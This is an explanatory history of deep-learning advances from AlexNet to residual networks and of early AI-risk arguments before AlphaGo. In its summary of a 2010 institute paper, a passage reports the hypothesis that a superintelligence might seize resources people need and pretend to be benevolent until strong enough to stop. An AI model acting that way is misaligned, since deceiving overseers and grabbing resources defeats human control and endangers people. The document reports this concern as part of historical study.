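# Deep-learning results of 2012 to 2015 and the rise of concern about AI risk before AlphaGo

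## What did neural networks and worry about AI look like before 2012?

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units, with numerical weights that are adjusted by training on examples. Between 2012 and 2015, neural networks made sudden gains at recognising photographs, playing Atari video games and translating sentences. In the same years, several prominent people began to warn publicly about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, especially by pursuing goals people did not intend. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. A few funders began to pay for research on the problem. All of this happened before March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in front of a worldwide audience.

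Neural network research and worry about AI both go back decades, and before 2012 they had very little to do with each other. The timing alone is therefore not enough evidence that the deep-learning results of 2012 to 2015 caused the worry.

### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a network takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One popular function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output then goes to units in the next layer. If the inputs are the pixels of a photograph and the last layer has one unit per category, the program's answer is the category whose unit has the highest output. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, so that the program itself finds useful features of the data. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015),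 three of the researchers who did most to develop the method, compare the weights to knobs. A typical deep-learning system may have hundreds of millions of them, far too many for anyone to set by hand.

Training sets a network's weights by correcting errors. The smallest possible network is a single unit with a single weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the unit outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low if the correct output is 3. A standard measure of the error is half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs, here ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.

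The gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases, shows which way to move the weight and how far. For this error measure, it equals the difference between output and target, times the input, or (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51, for example, reduces the error from 2 to about 1.96, a drop of roughly four times the increase in weight. The procedure therefore moves the weight against the gradient by a small fraction of the gradient's size. If the fraction is a tenth, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and the procedure repeats from there.

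| Round | Weight | Output (target 3) | Error | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.72 | −2.40 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 0.26 | −1.44 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 2.57 | 0.09 | −0.86 |

This procedure, called gradient descent, gradually moves the weight towards 1.5, where the error is zero. In a real network, a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the later layers, which makes its gradient harder to calculate. Backpropagation, which several groups discovered independently in the 1970s and 1980s, solves this by working backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to get each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. In practice, researchers estimate the gradient from a few examples at a time, then measure the trained network's performance on a test set it has never seen.

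All of this is supervised learning, in which the program learns from examples that somebody has labelled with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives a reward, a number such as the points in a game. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so it has to find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward may arrive long after the action that earned it.

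People outside the field often confused neural networks with reinforcement learning, and people inside it sometimes did too. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that a critic had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network, when it is only a framework that separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them. The distinction matters for AI risk because someone has to supply the motives. Russell made this point to the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to its notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said that teaching a machine by reward still requires someone to define what counts as good, because someone has to specify when the reward arrives.

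### Why neural networks were a minor method in 2010

All of these techniques existed before 2010. Networks trained by backpropagation had worked well on handwriting, and by the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's version to process cheques, but the networks failed on larger and more complex images. According to LeCun and colleagues, most machine-learning researchers had abandoned the approach by the late 1990s, and specialists in vision and speech ignored it.

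Many researchers had respectable reasons to doubt neural networks. They expected gradient descent to get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although much better settings exist elsewhere. They also doubted that a program could learn useful features with so little built-in knowledge. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may look nearly identical. Engineers usually designed features by hand to tell such cases apart, then gave those features to a simpler classifier.

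The favourite classifier was the support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin and has tidy mathematics. The journalist Timothy B. Lee took an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks "had become a backwater", he recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

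That impression was a little out of date. Around 2006, researchers brought together by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research found a way to train deep networks one layer at a time without labels, and then fine-tune the whole network with backpropagation. Graphics processors, chips built for video games, made training ten or twenty times faster. In 2009 a deep network set a record on a small-vocabulary speech recognition test, and by 2012 networks developed from it were running in Android phones. Anyone who followed speech recognition closely could see this evidence, but few people drew large conclusions from it, and the fear of local minima, which turned out to be mostly unfounded, was still common.

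### Who already worried, and on what grounds

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, nearly fifty years before the deep-learning boom. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

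Later writers on AI risk have focused on that proviso, but Good moved on quickly. He was mostly hopeful. His opening sentence says that human survival depends on building the machine early. He put its worth at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but conceded that the value might be negative and that the human race might become redundant. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later objected, in *Technological Singularity*, that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good's argument also leaves open how much each improvement in a machine's design would help with the next, and if the gains shrink fast enough there is no explosion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

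Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a neural network. He reasoned that because the brain works in parallel on an enormous scale, the machine probably would too, and that it would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He called this engineering guess speculative, and nothing neural networks could do in 1965 supported it. His argument for an intelligence explosion applies equally well to a machine of any other design.

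By the 2000s the most persistent advocate of the worry was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its original purpose, according to its Wikipedia article, was to speed up the development of AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005. The institute was tiny. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, found that three donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, had given $323,000 in 2007, much of that year's support, and that the institute's reserves could not cover a year of spending. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and founded the web forum LessWrong.

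In a book chapter that he drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) saw the danger in misplaced confidence. Researchers might combine algorithms that work, without any deep understanding of how the combined system works, and believe only out of hope that the result would be friendly. He compared them to earlier researchers who had believed that a network trained by backpropagation would simply turn out "intelligent", which he thought closer to alchemy than to civil engineering. In 2006 the passage was a jibe at a method that had disappointed people, though a reader today may take it for a prediction about deep learning.

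*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) is the institute's fullest short statement of its case. They worried that a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task) would be indifferent to people, and they dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. People need scarce resources to survive, but a superintelligence might have other uses for them, and almost any goal would give it a reason to take them. It might also pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop. Their remedy was "Friendly AI", a system whose good intentions stay fixed while it rewrites itself. One way they considered to achieve this was to have the machine learn human values by observing people and asking them questions. This was an early version of what others later called value alignment, making a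 machine's goals match what people want.

Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to build human-level AI and that they could not be confident of seeing it within a few decades. They still took the possibility seriously, citing better machine-learning algorithms, corporate spending, faster hardware, very large datasets and insights from neuroscience. They cited no neural-network result, and they suspected that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insight. Many people concluded nearly the opposite after 2012. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, argued in the slides of *Intelligence Explosion* that the success of deep learning supported the "hardware hypothesis". He said the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

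Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had also chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz convened it in 2008, while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

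In their interim report as chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. They wanted the public to know about the "low likelihood" of such outcomes. They also drew a contrast with the biologists of 1975, who had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing. The panel still saw value in more research on verifying how complex systems behave.

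People usually remember the panel's verdict as "too far off to matter", which is Russell's summary in the notes of his 2014 talk with GiveWell. The interim report is more about likelihood than dates, though the two are hard to separate. *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), in The New York Times, reports that participants agreed they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer of *2001*. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports a different view from one panel member. David McAllester told the blogger that machines able to out-think people could arrive within a couple of decades and would certainly arrive eventually.

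Good and Yudkowsky reasoned about what would follow if someone built a machine with intelligence and goals. The AAAI panel was calm partly because the field was progressing slowly, so a burst of fast progress could in principle make its members more worried. It could affect the argument from goals much less, because that argument had never depended on the pace of progress.

### What counts as citing a result

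The best evidence of whether a result moved someone is what that person said at the time. A contemporary citation is a statement made before AlphaGo's match of March 2016 in which the speaker names a result as a reason for concern. If the speaker named the result only after the match, already knowing how AI had developed, the statement is a later recollection.

The cut-off is there because hindsight can change what people remember. For *Ego, fear and money* (2023), Metz, Weise and colleagues interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs about these years. The story that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, to Thiel in 2010, when few people took an interest in AI, comes from those interviews. Such testimony is good evidence that a meeting took place but much weaker evidence about which experiment impressed whom, because by 2023 everyone involved had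 seen ChatGPT and knew which experiments had turned out to matter.

The speaker must also name a specific advance. In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell that AI risk needed attention now because progress in many subareas had accelerated and the design of autonomous systems had advanced. The date is early enough, but he did not name the subareas. He may have meant neural networks, self-driving cars, or both, so a reader who assumes he meant the famous result of 2012 is guessing. Selman's slides, undated but by his own account from about five years after the panel, are more specific. He says the mood among AI researchers changed mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work, and he lists deep learning among the causes of faster progress. That is stronger evidence than a general mention of "rapid progress", though he names a method rather than an experiment.

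The speaker's earlier beliefs also matter. Russell had raised the question of what success in AI would bring in a 1994 textbook passage. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, had published on the ethics of superintelligent machines in 2003. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had put the chance of death from an AI disaster in double digits in a phone call transcribed in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). The results of 2012 therefore cannot have caused these people's initial worry. They could still have shortened their timelines or persuaded them that colleagues would now listen, but showing this would take separate evidence, such as a changed forecast. An interview that does not mention the results is harder to interpret, since someone speaking briefly may leave out what changed their mind.

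## How did AlexNet win the ImageNet contest in 2012?

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is what most people mean by that year's deep-learning breakthrough. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They entered it as "SuperVision"; the name AlexNet came later. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, appeared in December 2012, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) republished it with a new prologue and epilogue. The body of the paper is evidence of what they thought in 2012, but they wrote the prologue and epilogue in hindsight.

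### The contest

The contest began in 2010. Its photographs came from ImageNet, a much larger collection of more than 14 million images organised by the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the organisers queried image search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. A picture might need agreement from five workers to count as a Burmese cat, but from far fewer to count as a cat. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images themselves, they found five wrong labels.

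In 2012 each team received 1,281,167 labelled training images in 1,000 categories, plus 50,000 for tuning. The organisers withheld the labels of another 100,000 test images. They had modelled the contest on an earlier one, PASCAL VOC, which had 20 categories and about 22,000 images. ImageNet's categories included 120 dog breeds, whereas PASCAL VOC had a single category for dogs.

Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple. The organisers allowed five guesses per image so that programs weren't penalised for also naming the other fruit. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses is the official label. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, but this ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 they used the top-5 error alone.

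### Convolution

AlexNet's input was a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image instead of connecting every unit in the first layer to every number. A filter is a small grid of weights. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products.

Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness 0, 0, 9 and 9, and a filter has two weights, −1 and 1. The filter fits in three positions, and its outputs are 0, 9 and 0. The 9 marks the spot where dark turns to bright. Since the same two weights apply at every position, the network has to learn what an edge looks like only once. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels in a photograph belong together and that a pattern means much the same in one corner as in another, and both assumptions are mostly true.

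AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so each had 363 weights. They moved four pixels at a time, which gave a grid of 55 × 55 positions and 290,400 outputs altogether. (Strictly, 55 positions need an image three pixels wider, or a thin blank margin around it.) The saving in weights comes in two stages:

| Design of the first layer | Weights needed |
| --- | --- |
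| Every output depends on every input | 150,528 × 290,400 ≈ 43.7 billion |
| Every output depends only on its own 11 × 11 patch | 363 × 290,400 ≈ 105 million |
| The same 96 filters serve all 3,025 positions | 363 × 96 = 34,848 |

So the convolutional layer needs about a millionth as many weights. No computer in 2012 could have trained the version with 43.7 billion weights, and 1.3 million photographs would have been far too few to determine their values.

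### The rest of the network

Each sum then goes through a rectified linear unit, which turns negative numbers into 0. In the example above, a bright-to-dark edge would give −9, which becomes 0, so the filter responds to edges in one direction only. Older networks used S-shaped functions that flatten out for large inputs, where the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely change. On a smaller set of images, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer network with rectified linear units reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped function. They ranked the rectified units first among the unusual features of their design, and wrote that they could not have experimented with networks of this size without them.

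The next step is pooling, in which the program divides each filter's grid of outputs into overlapping 3 × 3 neighbourhoods and keeps only the largest number in each. This shrinks the grid from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27. It also loses some information about exactly where a feature was, but that does little harm if the task is to name the object.

The second layer runs its own filters over the pooled outputs of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges. Three more convolutional layers build on the layers below them in the same way. Pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. The network ends with three fully connected layers, in which every unit is connected to every output of the layer below.

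| Layer | Filters or units | Outputs | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
| 6 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
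| 7 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, which Krizhevsky and colleagues round to 60 million. The five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of them, but removing any one of the middle layers made the network's first guess wrong on about another 2% of the images.

A function called softmax converts the 1,000 outputs of the last layer, one per category, into probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of the correct label. The error for an image is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the error is 0.69 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01.

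The filters in the second layer are 48 deep, although the first layer has 96 filters, because Krizhevsky split the network between two graphics cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he put half of the filters on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. In every training run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to edges regardless of colour, and those on the other mostly to colour, although nobody had programmed them to.

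### How the team stopped it memorising

A network with 60 million weights can memorise its training images and then fail on new ones, a problem known as overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave a rough sense of the risk. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply around 12 million bits, which is not much for setting 60 million weights.

One of their two main remedies for overfitting was data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering the originals without making their labels wrong. They reduced each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, then cut random patches of 224 × 224 from it and also used the mirror images. By their count this multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to one another. They also varied the colours slightly, since a change in lighting doesn't change what an object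 is, and this alone cut first-guess errors by more than one percentage point.

The other remedy was dropout, which switches off each unit in layers 6 and 7 with a probability of one half in each round of training. Because a unit can't rely on any particular other unit to correct its errors, it has to learn features that are useful in combination with many different sets of units. On the test images, all the units are active, and the program halves the outputs of those two layers to compensate. The effect is rather like averaging a huge number of different networks, but training takes only about twice as many rounds as it would without dropout.

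Training took five to six days. It went through the images about 90 times in batches of 128, updating the weights about 840,000 times. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, estimates that this took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and would have taken an ordinary processor of the time well over a month. The speed mattered because the network had to be trained many times. Krizhevsky, whom Hinton credits with making the network work, spent about a year adjusting the settings and retraining, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*. At a month per run, he could have made only about a dozen attempts in that time.

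### How big was the win?

The official results on ImageNet's website list two entries from SuperVision, the AlexNet team. The entry trained only on the supplied data had an error rate of 16.4%, and the one that also used images from the wider ImageNet collection had 15.3%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. Most accounts compare 26.2% with 15.3%, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison because the runner-up did not use the extra images.

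The 16.4% error rate came from averaging the predictions of five networks, and the 15.3% from averaging seven, two of which had first been trained on about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points. The Tokyo team had also averaged several classifiers, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that SuperVision "almost halved the error rate". The reduction was 42% with the extra data and 37% without it, so "almost halved" is generous, but the margin was extraordinary by the standards of the contest. The next three teams finished within one percentage point of one another, at 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. All three extracted standard hand-designed features, summarized them statistically, and fed the summaries to simple classifiers. The Oxford team described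 its entry as "a conventional pipeline". The 2011 winner had used the same method and scored 25.8%, so another year of work on it had produced no visible gain, although a change of categories makes the two years slightly hard to compare.

AlexNet won against a small field. The organisers' ImageNet slides list 107 registrations, but only six teams competed in classification. The scoring was also lenient, allowing five guesses per image. On the validation images, the best version of AlexNet got its first guess wrong 36.7% of the time. Still, the organisers' analysis found AlexNet ahead of the Tokyo entry in nearly every category, so the win did not depend on a few easy ones.

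### What was new about it

Few of AlexNet's individual components were new. Backpropagation and convolutional networks were more than twenty years old. Vinod Nair and Hinton had published on rectified linear units in 2010, other groups had already cropped and distorted training images, and a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber had trained convolutional networks on graphics processors in 2011. Dropout was new, but Hinton's group had released it a few months earlier. Overlapping pooling reduced top-5 error by only 0.3 percentage points.

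Nobody had trained a network this large on this much labelled data before. The paper credits Krizhevsky's fast convolution code with making it practical. In the 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave even more weight to the data, calling the labelled collection that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had put together the "essential missing ingredient". AlexNet won without the layer-by-layer training of 2006, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had expected to help but skipped to keep the experiments simple.

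The 2012 paper reported that all its experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". I think this matters more than the error rate for judging how far the method might go, because it implies that progress did not have to wait for a new idea. It is also close to the "hardware hypothesis" that Selman later drew from the success of deep learning. But the paper also noted that its networks were still "many orders of magnitude" short of the part of the human visual system that recognises objects.

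AlexNet's original source code became public only in 2025. Google owned it by then, and eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source* reports that the release took five years of negotiation. The Computer History Museum's announcement, *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), presents the release as an act of preservation. Other programs called AlexNet had circulated for years, but people had rebuilt them from the paper. Historians can now check the paper against the original code. The release does not by itself change the account of how the network worked, and other researchers had not needed to wait for it, because Krizhevsky had published his convolution code in 2012.

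### The contests of 2013 and 2014

The rest of the field adopted convolutional networks almost at once. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. The table shows the winners' errors when using only the supplied training data, as reported by Russakovsky and colleagues.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
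| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional networks | 6.7% |

The images and categories stayed the same from 2012 on. The error fell by another 9.7 percentage points in the two years after AlexNet, slightly more than it had fallen in 2012, so by the end of 2014 AlexNet's result no longer looked like luck.

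Clarifai, Matthew Zeiler's company, won the 2013 contest with an average of several related networks. Histories often name the winner as ZFNet, the network Zeiler built with Rob Fergus at New York University, which scored 13.5%. Zeiler and Fergus arrived at ZFNet using a method they described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They ran a trained network backwards, from a strongly active unit to the pixels that had activated it. Units in the second layer responded to corners and patches of colour, those in the third to textures such as mesh, and those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs. Some units in the fifth layer responded to whole objects, such as keyboards. One unit responded to photographs that seemed unrelated, and the method showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

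Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over the test images to see which parts mattered. When it covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, which is good evidence that the network was using the dog and not just its surroundings. Their visualizations of AlexNet showed some poor filters in the first layer. They reduced the error by shrinking the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and moving them two pixels at a time instead of four.

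Zeiler and Fergus undertook the work because, they wrote, nobody clearly understood why these networks performed so well, and without that understanding, building better models was "trial-and-error". Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2006, but Zeiler and Fergus were worried about bad science, not danger.

In 2014 the two leading teams built deeper networks in different ways. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes networks of 16 to 19 layers that use 3 × 3 filters throughout. Two such filters in succession cover a 5 × 5 patch with 18 weights per channel instead of 25, and allow an extra rectified linear unit between them. The network, known as VGG, came second with an error rate of 7.3%. Simonyan and Zisserman had both been on the Oxford team whose "conventional pipeline" had an error rate of 27.0% two years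 earlier.

GoogLeNet, from Google, had 22 layers. Each of its main building blocks applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results. To reduce computation, 1 × 1 filters cut the number of channels before the larger filters run. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports that GoogLeNet had a twelfth of AlexNet's weights. The figures in the paper's table add up to about 6.8 million, which is nearer a ninth, and the survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) gives 7 million, against 138 million for VGG.

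Szegedy and colleagues concluded that most of the recent progress came from new ideas and better designs, not just from hardware and bigger models. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2012 advice to wait for faster chips. GoogLeNet's small number of weights and the unchanged training set partly support it. But despite having few weights, GoogLeNet needed about 1.5 billion multiplications per image, compared with about a billion for AlexNet as estimated in *Dive into Deep Learning*, and the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven such networks. Ideas and computing power were both improving, and the contest results don't show how much each contributed.

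### Speech and the "cat" experiment

People later grouped two other 2012 results with AlexNet. One was in speech recognition, where researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper. Their deep networks identified the speech sound in each fraction of a second of audio, and beat the established statistical method on several large tests. Progress had been building since the small-vocabulary record of 2009, and it reached ordinary users sooner than progress in image recognition did, but no single contest or dramatic margin made it famous.

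In the "cat" experiment, Quoc Le, Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and others at Google and Stanford trained a very large network on ten million unlabelled still frames from YouTube, and one of its units came to respond to cat faces. The press covered it enthusiastically. Metz and colleagues recall it as the moment AI reached the public, when a program identified cats "with 16% accuracy". That figure is actually how often the network, after further training with labels, put ImageNet photographs of all kinds into the right one of some 22,000 categories. It was an impressive result, since random guessing would succeed about once in 22,000 tries. The experiment led to less technically than AlexNet did, because the systems that won the following contests all learned from labelled images.

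### The auction

Companies reacted within weeks. Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese internet company Baidu, knew Hinton and recognized the importance of the result. Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join. Hinton declined, consulted lawyers and decided to hold an auction. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, whose main asset was its founders.

In December 2012, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever auctioned their company from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where they were attending the conference at which they presented the AlexNet paper (Metz 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind took part. DeepMind, still a small start-up, soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. At $44 million, with Baidu and Google still bidding, Hinton stopped the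 auction and chose Google, because the three wanted to work there. Metz takes the sequence of bids from documents, so it is more reliable than most of what people remember about these years.

The purchase became public in March 2013. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, told MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* that Google had attracted Hinton by asking whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". In December 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to head its own research centre. In January 2014 the blog Marginally Interesting (2014) listed these moves together with a new Amazon laboratory under Ralf Herbrich. Readers of the technology press could therefore see that large firms were recruiting the field's best-known researchers well before AlphaGo, even without knowing the price.

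Hassabis had always told DeepMind's staff that the company would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After watching the large firms bid for three people, he decided that DeepMind could not compete with them for talent and would have to sell. Google bought the company in January 2014, for $650 million according to Metz and colleagues, and agreed to the founders' demands for a ban on military use and an independent ethics board.

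## Did computers beat people at recognising images in 2015?

In February 2015, Microsoft and then Google reported that their neural networks had made fewer errors than a person on the ImageNet contest's test. The human score came from one man, and Microsoft's lead over him was 0.16 percentage points, too small to mean anything. A Microsoft network had a clearer lead in December, on a test that suited machines better than people. These claims could not have prompted the open letter on AI that Russell helped to write. The letter mentions image classification, but it appeared in January 2015, before anyone had claimed that a computer beat a person at this test.

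### Where the human figure came from

The contest's organisers measured human performance in 2014. Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford doctoral student on their team, built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator picked five categories for each photograph. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they did not realise the right category was on the list, so Russakovsky and colleagues relied on two annotators who had practised.

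Karpathy was the more accurate of the two human labellers. He writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet", and that the job required learning a lot about dog breeds. He practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute, though difficult dogs or monkeys could take several minutes. He got 76 wrong (5.1%), while GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 contest, got 102 of the same images wrong (6.8%).

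The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the mistakes came from overlooking the right category. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same 258 images was 5.8%, so whether people were still ahead of machines in 2014 depended on who was tested.

The two annotators also made different mistakes. Of the 204 images that both labelled, Karpathy missed 11 and the second annotator missed 24, but only five were missed by both. If an image counts as correct whenever either annotator was right, the human error rate is 2.4%, half of GoogLeNet's 4.9% on the same images. This scoring is generous, because in practice someone would have to know which annotator to believe when the two disagreed.

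### How the networks improved

The three machine results of 2015 all depended on making deep networks easier to train. Microsoft's work on its first result began with the starting weights, which researchers choose at random. If the weights are too small, each layer weakens the signal, and if they are too large, each layer amplifies it. The effect compounds, so thirty layers that each halve the signal leave less than a billionth of it. When the weights are too small, the gradients also shrink as they pass back through the layers, so the early layers barely learn.

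An earlier method for setting the starting weights was designed for units that only add up their inputs. A rectified linear unit also turns about half of its sums into zero, which halves the average squared size of the signal at every layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, compensated by drawing the weights with a variance of 2/n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. For a 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels, n is 2,304 and a typical starting weight is about 0.03. Over 30 layers, the old method shrinks the signal by a factor of about 33,000. A 30-layer network learned with the new weights but never began to learn with the old ones.

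The 30-layer network still did worse than a similar network with 14 layers, with a top-5 error of 16.6% against 13.3%. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore kept their contest networks to about 20 layers and made some of them wider. They also replaced the rectified linear unit with a version that multiplies negative sums by a learned fraction. When they averaged the predictions of six networks, the top-5 error on the test images was 4.94%, and they announced that they had surpassed human-level performance.

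Google's result followed within days. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, addressed the problem that good starting weights do not stay good, because every update changes the numbers that later layers receive. Throughout training, their method takes each unit's values from a small batch of images, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and so do 200, 400, 600 and 800. The network then learns a scale and a shift for each unit, so it can undo the correction where that helps.

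Because the signals stay within a steady range, each training step can change the weights more. Google's network reached its previous accuracy after 2.1 million steps instead of 31 million. Without the normalisation, changing the weights at the same rate sent them to infinity. An average of six such networks had an error rate of 4.82%, "exceeding the accuracy of human raters", in Ioffe and Szegedy's words.

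The Microsoft team then returned to why extra layers made networks worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that the deeper networks made more errors even on their training images, which rules out overfitting. A deeper network can always match a shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but gradient descent was failing to find that solution.

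Their remedy was the residual connection, a shortcut that adds the input of a small block of layers to its output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the block outputs F(x) + x. If x is 7 and the best output is 7.2, the layers have to produce only the missing 0.2. If the best output is 7, they can produce 0, which training can achieve by pushing their weights towards zero.

| Layers | Error without shortcuts | Error with shortcuts |
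| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The errors in the table count only the network's first guess. The shortcuts added no weights, so the comparison is unusually clean. Adding layers raised the ordinary network's error but lowered the residual network's. He and colleagues then built a 152-layer network that needed less computation than the 19-layer VGG network of 2014. But on a smaller set of images, a network of 1,202 layers did worse than one of 110, probably because it overfitted.

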